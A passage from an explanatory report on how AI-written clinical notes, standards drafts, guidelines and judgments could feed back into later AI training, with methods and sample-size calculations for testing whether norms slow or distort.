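| 75% real, 25% synthetic | 6.2 |

A modest amount of real text helped a lot, while extra synthetic text made prediction worse. The larger synthetic collection kept slightly more variety, with 84 different words in the output instead of 62, but both vocabularies are too small to be useful to a radiologist.

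The filter used a larger language model to convert each report into a list of numbers, so that similar reports had similar lists. It kept the three quarters of synthetic reports closest to real ones, and favoured the least typical real reports. Favouring atypical reports is the opposite of selecting typical prose, and it makes sense if the aim is to preserve rare findings. But the filter works only if someone already knows which reports are real.

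The abstract's claim that mixing in real data and filtering "effectively preserves diversity" is too generous for text. With the mixture, the model could still read real reports but could not write varied ones. When a quarter of the data was real, its output had only 43 different words, fewer than with no real data, and filtering raised this to 93. The starting vocabulary was 3,611 words according to one passage and 6,025 according to another.

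He and colleagues recommend that at least 50 to 75 per cent of the training data be real. They caution that this threshold may not apply elsewhere, and their results support this. When they ran a similar test on a model that generates X-ray images, training only on synthetic data raised the share of male patients from 53 to about 70 per cent. Of the mixtures they tested, one with half real data best restored the original balance of sexes, while one with three quarters real data best preserved the spread of ages.

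### How closely a hospital resembles the experiment

Total replacement is the least realistic part of the design. A hospital that adopts an AI scribe still has its old records, and some of its doctors still write their own notes. He et al. accept that contamination may build up more gradually in practice. The study also left the synthetic text unedited between generations, whereas doctors correct at least some of what a scribe writes.

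A model's size matters less than whether anyone retrains it. Yuksel's hospital uses a model almost 30 times larger than the largest that He and colleagues fine-tuned on notes, and supplies it with current records through retrieval. Such a system can repeat a false finding from an old note, but doing so won't degrade its weights.

Hospital notes also contain new information about real patients. GPT-2 generated its radiology reports from only the word "Findings:", so nothing could correct its drift towards common phrases. But when a patient describes chest pain, a scribe will usually record it. This should considerably slow the loss of rare conditions from the notes, because patients keep coming in with them.

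But real input doesn't always protect a model, as the X-ray test shows. If the reports in the training data are marked "normal" regardless of the image, a model learns to ignore the image. Data from new patients protects a model only as long as the signed notes describe those patients accurately.

In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), the telehealth company Included Health compared its AI scribe's drafts with the notes that clinicians signed, which it treated as "ground truth". The drafts were on average 4 per cent longer than the signed notes but similar in meaning, and the researchers concluded that clinicians mainly edited for conciseness.

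If an AI scribe invents an examination in 100 notes and clinicians delete 60 of the inventions, comparing the drafts with the signed notes finds 60 errors and counts the other 40 as correct. If the clinicians come to trust the tool and delete only 20, the measured errors fall to 20, although the scribe hasn't improved. A developer who then retrained the scribe on those signed notes would be teaching it to invent examinations.

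Outsiders can rarely check whether this is happening. ASPE's *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research* (2026), a report for the US health department, finds that most medical AI models learn from proprietary data. Of the public datasets it identifies, about a third are synthetic, and fewer than half include documentation of how they were built or labelled. The report recommends supplementing real data with synthetic data. This is compatible with He and colleagues' results as long as the synthetic data is marked as synthetic, but signed AI drafts in a hospital archive often won't be.

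The experiment is best treated as a worst case. It would most closely match a hospital with a small specialist model, nearly universal use of the scribe, light editing, and frequent retraining on recent signed notes alone. A hospital that never retrains its scribe faces the risks of retrieval, copying and imitation, which He and colleagues didn't test.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) presents the most pessimistic forecast. "Autophagy" means self-eating, and Shih uses the phrase for medical AI that loses its diagnostic reliability by learning from its own unverified output. Shih argues that the most important information in medicine often lies in rare diseases and unusual symptoms. Because language models favour common wordings, Shih expects repeated training on AI-written records to replace these unusual cases with reassuring, average ones.

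Shih calls the result "interpretative drift", in which the model's descriptions of patients become blander even though the patients stay the same. Ordinary drift happens when patients change, as in an epidemic, and the model no longer fits them. Shih imagines a cancer scan with an intensely active spot. The model copies the measurement correctly but describes the activity as normal, when the spot is a growing tumour. The accurate number makes the wrong interpretation look trustworthy.

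Computer scientists have not "definitively established", as Shih claims, that training on synthetic data inevitably leads to irreversible collapse. Shih cites Shumailov and colleagues for this, but their models got only slightly worse when some of the original data stayed in the training set. In tests by He and colleagues, whom Shih relies on for several other claims, mixing in real data also largely preserved the model's ability to predict real reports. Collapse is a likely outcome of one way of training models, and developers can avoid training them that way.

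Later in the article, Shih concedes that the imagined chain of errors is speculative, that nobody has observed it at scale, and that its timing in hospitals with human reviewers is unknown. Shih still argues for precaution, on the grounds that the mechanism is plausible and the possible harm is much greater than the burden of guarding against it. Shih proposes labelling AI-assisted entries and keeping a separate store of records written without AI, but admits that adding the labels to old systems would be expensive, and that relying on the separate store would leave less data for training and could entrench old biases.

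The precautionary argument holds even if interpretative drift is not inevitable. A hospital can decide next year to stop retraining a model, but if it hasn't recorded which notes began as AI drafts, it may never be able to find out. The evidence for the drift itself is weaker. The X-ray model of He and colleagues became falsely reassuring by producing nearly identical reports, which a hospital would notice quickly. Nobody has shown a model whose interpretations turn benign while its reports stay varied and its measurements stay accurate.

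### Prediction models that change their own data

Hospitals had a related problem before they had AI scribes. A model that predicts which patients are likely to die can prompt doctors to treat those patients sooner. If the treatment works, the record shows patients with alarming test results who survived.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a certain pattern of results, and 300 of them would die with ordinary care. A model estimates their risk at 30 per cent and alerts the doctors, who give extra treatment that cuts the deaths to 100. A new model trained on these records estimates the risk at 10 per cent. If the hospital issues alerts only above 20 per cent, the alerts stop, the extra treatment may stop too, and deaths could rise back towards 300.

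I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a simulation of this kind based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. Researchers simulated the use of a model that predicts death, then retrained it once. The model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of patients not in danger whom it correctly does not flag, so doctors would have received more false alarms.

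One model can also make another less accurate. In a second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. When the hospital introduced both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. These losses are simulated, and real ones would depend on how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well their treatments worked.

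Keeping human-written records would not solve this problem, because nothing in the data is synthetic or false. The patients did have those results and did survive, but the retrained model has no information about why they survived. The researchers therefore advise hospitals to record when a prediction influenced a decision, and to simulate each model's updates at the site where it will be used.

AI scribes could feed into this loop if a prediction model uses clinical notes as input. A scribe that lists every symptom a patient mentions might make the same patients look sicker than doctors' brief notes did. A model trained on the brief notes would then overestimate their risk, and doctors might start ordering more tests, even if every signed note was accurate.

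### What has changed in patient care

So far the large studies of scribes have mostly measured clinicians' working time. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe, and compared changes in the two groups over the same period. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation. They also saw about half an extra patient a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so existing differences between the two groups may explain some of these results.

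That study didn't assess note quality or patient outcomes, as ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) points out. The randomised trial of two scribes reported one mild adverse event. This is reassuring about immediate harm, but a false finding in a note may harm a patient months later, when another doctor relies on it. None of these studies tested whether doctors who use scribes diagnose, examine or prescribe differently, so they can't show that a norm of care has stalled or changed.

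The effect on training is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues worry about "never-skilling", in which junior doctors fail to develop clinical reasoning because they never had to write it out. In the AMA survey, 70 per cent of doctors were very or somewhat concerned that students and residents would lose skills, while 28 per cent were as concerned about losing their own. The survey recorded opinions, and nobody has yet measured such a loss. Some teachers at Johns Hopkins want residents to show that they can write a sound note unaided before they use a scribe.

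How hospitals use the time that AI scribes save may affect care more than the wording of any note. Doctors could easily see half an extra patient a week. But if managers came to expect several more patients a day because a scribe does the writing, doctors would have less time to examine each patient and to notice when a draft describes an examination they never did.

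## Examining technical standards and clinical guidelines

A single sentence in a clinical guideline can change the treatment of everyone with a disease, while a clinical note rarely changes how other doctors work. The groups that write guidelines and technical standards publish few documents and number their versions. They also approve the wording collectively, so more people read an AI draft before it takes effect than in most courts or clinics, but an error they miss can spread further.

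### How a draft becomes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules that computers follow to exchange email and web pages. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision, sets out its procedure. Anyone can post a proposal, which expires after six months unless someone updates it. A working group debates and rewrites the proposal in public, largely by email, and then recommends it to a steering group. The steering group invites comments from the whole IETF for at least two weeks. If it finds the text sound and sees broad agreement, the IETF publishes the text as a numbered Request for Comments (RFC). People who disagree can appeal, first to the working group's chairs and ultimately to a separate board.

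A technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works on a draft until it reaches consensus, and the draft then needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the national members that vote (ISO, 2025). A confirmation vote follows.

Participants in standards work can use AI at every stage, to write a proposal, comment on someone else's or catch up on the debate. *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a July 2026 talk by Nottingham, presents a tool that lets a language model search the IETF's meetings, mailing lists, drafts and RFCs. Users can ask which objections a proposal is likely to meet. A model-written email can then feed back into the process through retrieval, because it goes into the archive and can influence the summary that the next participant reads before replying.

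### What the rules allow

In earlier guidance, ISO told committees not to put AI-generated text or images in any ISO content. In January 2025, IEC, the international body for electrical standards, allowed an exception for tools it supplied itself (IEC, 2025). In June 2026, ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) announced joint IEC and ISO guidance that makes permission depend on who provides the tool.

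| Use of AI | Participant's own tool | Tool from a national member | Tool from ISO or IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording and transcribing meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing a draft standard for clarity | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating a draft standard | No | Maybe | Yes |

The "maybe" depends on the results of pilot projects and later decisions. The list covers editing a draft but not writing one from scratch, although the guidance elsewhere permits AI-generated text from an approved tool. Editing can be hard to separate from writing, because a tool asked to clarify a clause can change a "should" to a binding "shall". Under the guidance, members should verify what a tool produces but don't have to label it, so a committee's files may not show which clauses began as AI drafts.

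The IETF was still debating its rules on AI in August 2026, when Farrell and Feng urged it to develop guidelines for AI-assisted email in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026). For RFCs, Carpenter proposes in *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026) that the listed authors take full responsibility for anything AI wrote, and marks as an open issue whether they should also disclose that AI wrote a substantial part. The proposal applies only to final copy, so people could still debate a draft for months without knowing that a model had written it.

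Disclosure would also miss some of the worst cases. In *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, John expects that people whose drafts suffer most from AI writing will lie about it, for instance because their employer pays a bonus for publishing an RFC.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has the loosest approach of these bodies. W3C's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), a note from its Advisory Board that W3C itself has not endorsed, treats using a model as a personal choice and holds each person responsible for the result. It recommends models for building demonstrations and writing tests, but warns that their text can contain subtle falsehoods and that their training data may lack the latest discussions.

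### Measuring AI style in internet drafts

*Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026) examined 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026. Software calculated statistics such as average word length from an excerpt of each draft. Four language models then read the excerpt and statistics, rated qualities such as hedging and originality, and produced a consensus score for how AI-like the draft was.

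The median score was 56 per cent in one working group and 12 per cent in another, but Jiménez attributes the groups' ranking to subject matter. Groups that write about abstract frameworks scored high, and groups that specify the exact layout of bytes scored low. Writing English as a second language also raised scores. The medians therefore can't be used to estimate how many drafts AI wrote.

Jiménez concludes that AI-like style is present but limited and, on early evidence, doesn't seem to be growing. Authors probably tidy their drafts before submission, which would hide some AI use. Jiménez gives no error rates from drafts of known origin, so the correction formula can't turn the scores into an AI share. Running the tool on drafts from before 2022 would at least show how much of each established group's score comes from its subject matter.

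### Working software as a check

Unlike court judgments, technical standards get an outside check when people build things from them. To reach the IETF's highest level, Internet Standard, a specification needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are in widespread use. If a clause is ambiguous, two programmers may read it differently and write programs that fail to communicate.

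The same check can miss an unnecessary requirement. Suppose a draft says that a server *should* close an idle connection after 30 seconds, and an AI edit changes "should" to "must". Two programmers who follow the new wording will still produce programs that work together. Like the word "written" in the leaking-roof judgment, the extra requirement causes no trouble in the cases people test.

Many standards never undergo the formal test. Salz and Bradner explain that the IETF usually doesn't require an implementation for Proposed Standard, the entry level. Housley, Crocker and Burger reported in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (2011) that the vast majority of specifications stopped at that level. Companies often implement these standards anyway, so ordinary use exposes many clauses that don't work.

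AI could also make the two implementations less independent. Nottingham notes that people now use it to implement standards as well as write them. If both programmers use the same model to turn an ambiguous clause into code, their programs may resolve the ambiguity the same way. The programs would then pass the test, even though a third programmer working from the text alone could build something incompatible.

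### How one clause spreads

Internet standards are tiny in number compared with judgments or clinical notes. RFCs date back to 1969, and the IETF's plenary slides show that the numbering had only reached 9998 by June 2026. The share of RFCs drafted by AI is therefore a poor guide to AI's influence. If AI had drafted 1 per cent of them, any one of those roughly 100 documents might contain a rule that every web browser follows.

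Authors also copy clauses deliberately. Carpenter describes copying between RFCs as normal, provided that authors acknowledge it, because rewording a carefully checked passage can introduce new interpretations and make systems incompatible. That is a sound reason to reuse good text, but authors would also copy a faulty clause if they trusted it.

ISO standards also spread through national editions. Between August and November 2025, national members voted on a draft amendment that adds generative AI to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). A standards catalogue also lists the amendment as SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025, where "EN" marks the European version and "SIST" the Slovenian one. If 30 countries reissued a definition this way, a training set containing every copy would give one committee's wording 30 times its proper weight. Someone searching the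 copies might also mistake them for 30 independent sources that agree.

Regulations extend the reach of a standard's clauses. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), an opinion article on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, notes that regulatory frameworks around the world refer to, incorporate or rely on RFCs. It also raises the problem of detecting undisclosed AI text in formal documents: "how would we know?"

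Errors are easier to correct in standards than in case law because standards have version numbers. Salz and Bradner's draft names seven earlier RFCs that it would make obsolete, so a search tool could exclude or label them. A model trained on the plain text of every RFC might still describe the three-level process that the IETF abandoned in 2011. Replacing a standard also doesn't change the contracts that cite it. If a contract names the 2023 edition, the supplier may have to follow its wording even after the committee has corrected it.

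ISO asks its members to review each standard at least every five years. If a committee does nothing, a ballot on the standard's technical soundness, national adoption and use in regulations starts automatically, according to the OECD. The IETF dropped its annual review of standards below the top level in 2011, so a faulty clause in one of those standards can last until someone volunteers to replace it.

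An AI-drafted clause could take these routes, but direct evidence of a feedback loop in technical standards is missing. Jiménez measured style and did not trace wording from one draft into later ones, and the standards bodies' rules don't show how often AI-drafted clauses do so.

### How AI comments could create a false consensus

Someone could flood a standards discussion with machine-written support. The IETF has some protection because its working group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. Nottingham also stresses the quality of arguments over their volume in instructions for AI assistants. At ISO, each country has one vote, cast by its national committee, so a thousand comments from one country could influence its vote but wouldn't give it another.

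A high volume of messages can still distort a discussion by exhausting participants. Suppose an expert has three hours a week for a mailing list and can read 60 messages at three minutes each. If AI-assisted participants raise the traffic from 50 messages a week to 150, the expert will miss more than half of them. An expert who gives up also stops objecting, and a chair could mistake that silence for agreement.

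Moriarty (2026) asked the IETF's leaders for guidance in February 2026, after another participant complained of "AI slop emails" in a couple of working groups. Nottingham reports that AI-generated drafts are flooding groups and that some participants appear to be bots. These first-hand accounts include no counts, and none documents a case in which a group mistook AI messages for consensus.

Farrell argues that the only rational response to a message that seems largely AI-written is to ignore it like spam. That would save time but also discard a real objection from an engineer who used a model to write in English. Feng, the other author, is such an engineer. Feng decides on a position first, has an AI assistant draft the email, and often asks for several revisions because the draft hedges too much.

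Such hedging could create a false consensus even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten engineers think a clause is unsafe, and each accepts an AI-drafted comment saying the clause "raises some considerations". The chair sees ten mild comments and approves the clause. In the essay experiment described earlier, heavy chatbot users were more likely to take no side, though nobody has run that experiment on a standards mailing list.

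Readers can't be sure of spotting AI text either. *Concern about AI-generated contributions in VCWG discussions* reports an informal poll in a W3C group that asked people to tell an AI-written passage from a human-written one. Four of the 16 respondents chose wrongly. With so few replies, the true error rate could be from about 7 to 52 per cent, a range that includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Meetings help people judge who understands a proposal, but according to the IETF's slides, 44 per cent of its community have never taken part in one.

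### AI in clinical guidelines

A guideline panel usually starts with a precise question, such as whether five days of a medicine work as well as ten. Researchers search for relevant studies, screen the results, extract the findings and assess how reliable they are. The panel then weighs benefits against harms, writes a recommendation and often invites comments before publication. Some panels maintain "living" guidelines, which they update as new evidence appears.

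According to the *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist*, AI could assist with guideline development from planning to the final appraisal. The protocol cites tests of AI in writing questions and gathering evidence. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, a July 2026 review, found only three studies that built AI or automation into any part of developing living guidelines. The studies suggest that language models can help panels watch for new evidence, but they are little evidence for trusting software with the whole process.

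Using AI to screen abstracts is attractive because the work is tedious, but it is risky because nobody reads what the software rejects. Suppose a search on the five-day course returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 40 are relevant. A tool that finds 95 per cent of the relevant abstracts and wrongly keeps 10 per cent of the others leaves 534 to read and discards two relevant trials. If people recheck a random 500 of the 4,466 rejected abstracts, they have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the two.

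Losing two trials out of 40 might make no difference if they were typical, but if they were the only two that included patients with weakened immune systems, the panel could recommend five days for everyone. If a developer then retrained the tool on the panel's decisions, it would learn to reject similar trials in the next update. The gap would persist even though the panel's record of included studies would look consistent.

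AI summaries of public comments could hide a gap in the same way. The panel needs the reasons in the comments much more than the number of people who gave them. If 300 people send similar, possibly AI-written, messages welcoming the shorter course, and one specialist explains why it is dangerous for transplant patients, a summary that ranks points by frequency might leave out the specialist's explanation.

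Repeating earlier wording is less of a risk for guidelines than for court judgments, because a recommendation in one edition doesn't count as evidence for the next. But some of the studies that panels consult draw on clinical notes, so if an AI scribe records examinations that never took place, those records could influence a guideline. No one has shown this happening, and the review of living guidelines did not examine whether AI use in one edition affected the next.

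The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, wants panels to document every AI tool, data source and method they use, according to the protocol. To put this into practice, it commissioned an addition to a widely used checklist, published in May as *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2026). To identify the trials a screening tool missed, a later panel needs the full list of abstracts the tool rejected and the version that rejected them, not just the tool's name.

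## Testing whether a norm has slowed or been distorted

Most norms change gradually, which makes it hard to tell whether AI drafts are slowing the change. But when an appeals court overrules a precedent or a panel revises a guideline, it is clear what the new rule is and roughly when it began. A custodian can use such a change as a test by comparing how quickly the new rule appears in AI-drafted and human-drafted documents.

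### Choosing a change and dating it

The change should be explicit and affect many documents. The US Supreme Court made such a change in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, when it told courts to decide for themselves the best reading of an unclear statute. For the previous forty years, under *Chevron*, courts had accepted a government agency's reading if it was reasonable. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, reports that courts cited the new decision more than 400 times in its first six months.

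Precedents that fade slowly make poor tests. *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (2026) gives the example of *Bivens*, a 1971 decision that let people claim damages from federal officials. The Supreme Court has weakened it without overruling it, so a judge who still relies on it isn't necessarily out of date.

Congress can also undo a court's reading of a statute by amending the statute (an override). *After the Override* (Widiss and Broughman, 2017) compared Supreme Court decisions that the Court had overruled, decisions that Congress had overridden, and similar decisions that neither had repudiated. Citations fell quickly after an overruling. After an override, they fell little faster than citations to the third group, which declined only with age. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss, 2020) reports that ten years after an override, courts still widely cited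 most overridden decisions as controlling law. One likely reason is that the leading research services took more than four years on average to flag these decisions as affected by later legislation.

Guidelines can be slow to change practice even without language models. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* (Ohbe, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) covers 213,099 patients treated in 791 hospitals before and after a 2020 revision of the guidelines. For most of the 26 recommendations that could be checked, the share of patients treated accordingly rose by less than 3 percentage points. Slow uptake today is therefore evidence of an AI effect only if it is slower than it would have been without AI.

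Practice may not change on the date a norm officially changes. Mureșan, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Trimester Cervical Length Screening in Routine Practice*, studied a Romanian clinic that raised its threshold for recommending progesterone, a hormone that reduces premature births in women with a short cervix, from about 20 to 25 millimetres. The clinic had no record of when it changed its policy. Among women whose cervix measured 20 to 24.9 millimetres, the share of reports that mentioned progesterone rose from 49.2 per cent in 2011–2016 to 73.3 per cent in 2017–2026. A statistical search put the most likely date of the change in 2017–2019.

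A custodian should record when the rule was announced, when research services flagged it, and when it entered the drafting tool's database. If AI-drafted judgments start applying the rule only after the database update, the delay probably came from retrieval, which is easier to fix than a model's training.

### Coding what each document does

Next, coders read later documents and record which rule each one applies, without knowing who or what drafted it. Suppose an appeals court rules that a text message counts as notice of a leaking roof. Coders could sort later judgments by whether they apply the new rule, apply the old rule requiring a letter, mix the two, or don't need to decide the point. Two people should code each judgment independently, so that the custodian can see how often they disagree.

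*Validate Your Authority* (2026) separates overruling a precedent from criticising or distinguishing it, and an uptake test needs similar distinctions. A judge who acknowledges the text-message ruling but explains why it doesn't cover a message sent to an old number hasn't ignored the new rule.

Counting citations takes less work than reading the judgments, but it can't show whether a particular citation was a mistake. An override usually applies only to later events, so a judge deciding an older dispute may be right to use the old rule. Coders therefore need the dates of both the events and the judgment. Citations to the new rule can also mislead. After Congress broadened the legal definition of disability in 2008, Widiss found courts that acknowledged the new statute and then applied interpretations it had clearly superseded. A keyword search for the statute would have counted those judgments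 as adopting the new rule.

Outcomes are no substitute for reading the reasoning either. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) coded 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Agencies won 57 per cent of them, compared with more than 70 per cent in studies of cases under *Chevron*. Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that *Loper Bright* was designed to produce a fall. But agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given them discretion. The reasoning in such cases resembles the old approach, but *Loper Bright* allows for such discretion, so an agency's win doesn't show that the court applied the old rule.

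A change in standard wording can also look like a change in practice. In 2023 the Romanian clinic stopped naming progesterone in some reports and instead used a general phrase about starting treatment "according to the prescription". A search for "progesterone" would have counted those reports as if the doctors had stopped recommending the drug. Mureșan and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a broader search.

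To test for distortion, coders also need to record any requirement found in neither the old rule nor the new one. Suppose AI-drafted judgments accept text messages only when the tenant keeps a screenshot, a condition the appeals court never mentioned. Coders who counted only uses of the old and new rules would record the new rule as adopted and miss the extra condition.

### Comparing the speed of uptake

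The custodian can now plot, for each group, the monthly share of documents that apply the new rule. If that share passes 50 per cent after eight months for human-drafted judgments and after 14 for AI-drafted ones, the gap is six months. The curves should run for at least two years, because uptake can be delayed. In *Potential impact of blood cholesterol guidelines on statin treatment*, statin use among patients with diabetes did not rise immediately after a 2013 guideline but increased in the second year.

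Judges who chose to use the tool may always have been slower than others to adopt new rules, so a gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the tool caused it. Comparing how both groups responded to a ruling from before the tool arrived can show whether they were. Suppose that a year after the text-message ruling, 45 per cent of tool users' judgments apply it, compared with 60 per cent of the other judges'. A year after an earlier ruling, before anyone had the tool, the figures for the same two groups were 50 and 62 per cent. The gap grew from 12 points to 15, so only 3 points of it appeared after the tool arrived.

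This comparison assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, which is more plausible if the two rulings were similar. *Overruled*, a study of how quickly federal appeals courts follow the Supreme Court when it overrules a precedent, found that the unanimity and complexity of the overruling decision both mattered. An earlier unanimous ruling on a simple point would therefore be a poor baseline for a complicated ruling that divided the court.

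*Loper Bright* could provide such a baseline. Very few federal judges said in late 2025 that they drafted decisions with AI, so the early decisions applying it mostly show how fast courts adopt a new rule when people do the drafting. If many judges later start using drafting tools, a custodian could compare their response to the next large legal change with the response to *Loper Bright*.

### How many documents the test needs

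Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares of documents that apply the new rule in the two groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For uptake of 60 and 45 per cent, the calculation is

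7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

so the test needs about 170 documents in each group. Telling 60 per cent from 55 would take about 1,530. With only 60 documents per group, the test would miss a real gap of 15 points more than 60 per cent of the time, so failing to find a gap would mean little.

Comparing the gap with an earlier one takes more documents, because all four shares are uncertain. Detecting a 15-point change in the gap requires about 340 documents in each of the four groups. If detector errors put a tenth of each group's documents in the wrong group, a 15-point gap would appear to be 12 points, and the sample would have to be larger still.

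Documents from the same institution also tend to resemble each other. In the Japanese study, differences between hospitals accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in 22 of the 26 recommendations. If each hospital uses either AI or human drafting throughout and supplies 20 documents, and 10 per cent of the variation is between hospitals, the required sample is 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1), which raises the 170 documents per group to about 490. If only one hospital has the tool, collecting more documents cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the hospital's other habits.

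These requirements rule out many changes that look promising. Mureșan and colleagues began with 20,168 pregnancies, but only 183 women had a measurement for which the old and new thresholds led to different advice. A court should likewise count only judgments in which the choice between a letter and a text message matters.

### Measuring variety

An uptake test only works for a known change. A tool might also prevent changes from starting by making judges' reasoning more alike, so a custodian should also measure how much their reasoning varies.

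The simplest measure is how many rare categories survive. The custodian lists exceptions and unusual arguments that judges used before the tool was introduced and checks how many still appear. Some will be missing by chance. An exception that occurs in 1 per cent of judgments has an 18 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 170, so if there are 20 such exceptions, three or four will probably be missing even if nothing has changed. A sample of the same size from judges without the tool shows how many losses to expect.

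The share of minority positions is better for tracking unresolved disagreements. Before the appeals court ruled, this measure would have been the share of judgments that accepted a text message.

The third measure, the effective number of authorities cited, shows whether citations are concentrating on a few cases. If pᵢ is the share of citations that go to authority i, the effective number is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

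The sum, with its minus sign, is called entropy. If judges cite four cases equally often, the effective number is 4. It is lower if they cite some of the four more often than others.

| Shares of citations | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 70%, 20%, 8%, 2% | 0.85 | 2.3 |

A simple count would give four authorities in both rows. But the effective number doesn't reflect which authority has which share. If a drafting tool swapped the shares of the most and least cited cases, the number would still be 3.6, so the custodian should also check the ranking.

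Samples of equal size can understate a difference in variety. A small sample captures nearly everything in a uniform collection but misses many of the rare items in a varied one. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, correct for this by estimating each sample's coverage, the share of the whole collection's citations that go to authorities already in the sample. If f₁ authorities appear once and f₂ appear twice among n citations,

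coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Suppose a sample of 200 citations from human-drafted judgments includes 20 authorities cited once and ten cited twice, giving a coverage of about 90 per cent. A sample of 200 citations from AI-drafted judgments includes four authorities cited once and four cited twice, giving a coverage of about 98 per cent. The custodian should randomly discard citations from the AI sample until its coverage is also 90 per cent before comparing the effective numbers.

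Wright and colleagues applied this method to factual claims instead of citations. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics and grouped claims that meant the same thing. Variety had generally risen over three years of model releases, but every system still produced a narrower range than a set of ordinary web search results. Letting a model retrieve web pages increased variety, while larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones. An upgrade could therefore widen or narrow the range of a court's drafts, so the variety measures need a new baseline whenever the tool changes.

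### Testing the drafting tool itself

A custodian can test the tool on closed files without waiting two years for signed documents to accumulate. The test set should mix files in which a recently changed rule affects the result with files in which the rule has not changed. Otherwise, a tool that reported a rule change every time would get a perfect score.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used three conditions that could also test a drafting tool. The model answered with no guideline text, with only the old recommendation, or with the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. Better retrieval should help if a court's tool fails without the new ruling but succeeds when someone supplies it. It won't be enough if the tool still fails with the ruling supplied.

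Models have made this second kind of mistake with court rulings. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 examples of the US Supreme Court explicitly overruling one or more earlier cases. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion and asked which cases it had overruled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 73.3 per cent correct, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 71.2 per cent. A model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit.

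When asked to identify an overruled case, GPT-5 was right 82 per cent of the time for opinions since 1954, but only 35 per cent for those before 1882. Archaic language may explain part of the difference, and the oldest group had only 17 opinions. The models tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones probably do better. A model that can identify an overruled case may still fail to apply the new rule in a draft.

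Medical benchmarks test whether models' answers reflect changes in advice. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusions. Eight models, most of them released in 2024, gave the outdated answer between 32 and 41 per cent of the time. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would have produced the outdated one 33 per cent of the time. The models did badly on these questions, but the result is weak evidence that they were biased towards old advice.

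*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a model's mistakes can lean towards old advice. Each of its 721 questions offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 per cent of the time, the outdated one 15.1 per cent, and the two wrong answers 2.9 per cent combined.

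Models also did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines appear more often in training data than new ones. If so, a model with a recent cut-off date may still not have learned recent guidelines.

Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. When given the updated evidence, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0 per cent of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9 per cent into its own recommendations. Its answers were clinically correct 91.6 per cent of the time, so many of the incomplete ones were still acceptable. Two doctors reviewed 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and judged 144 of them incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong.

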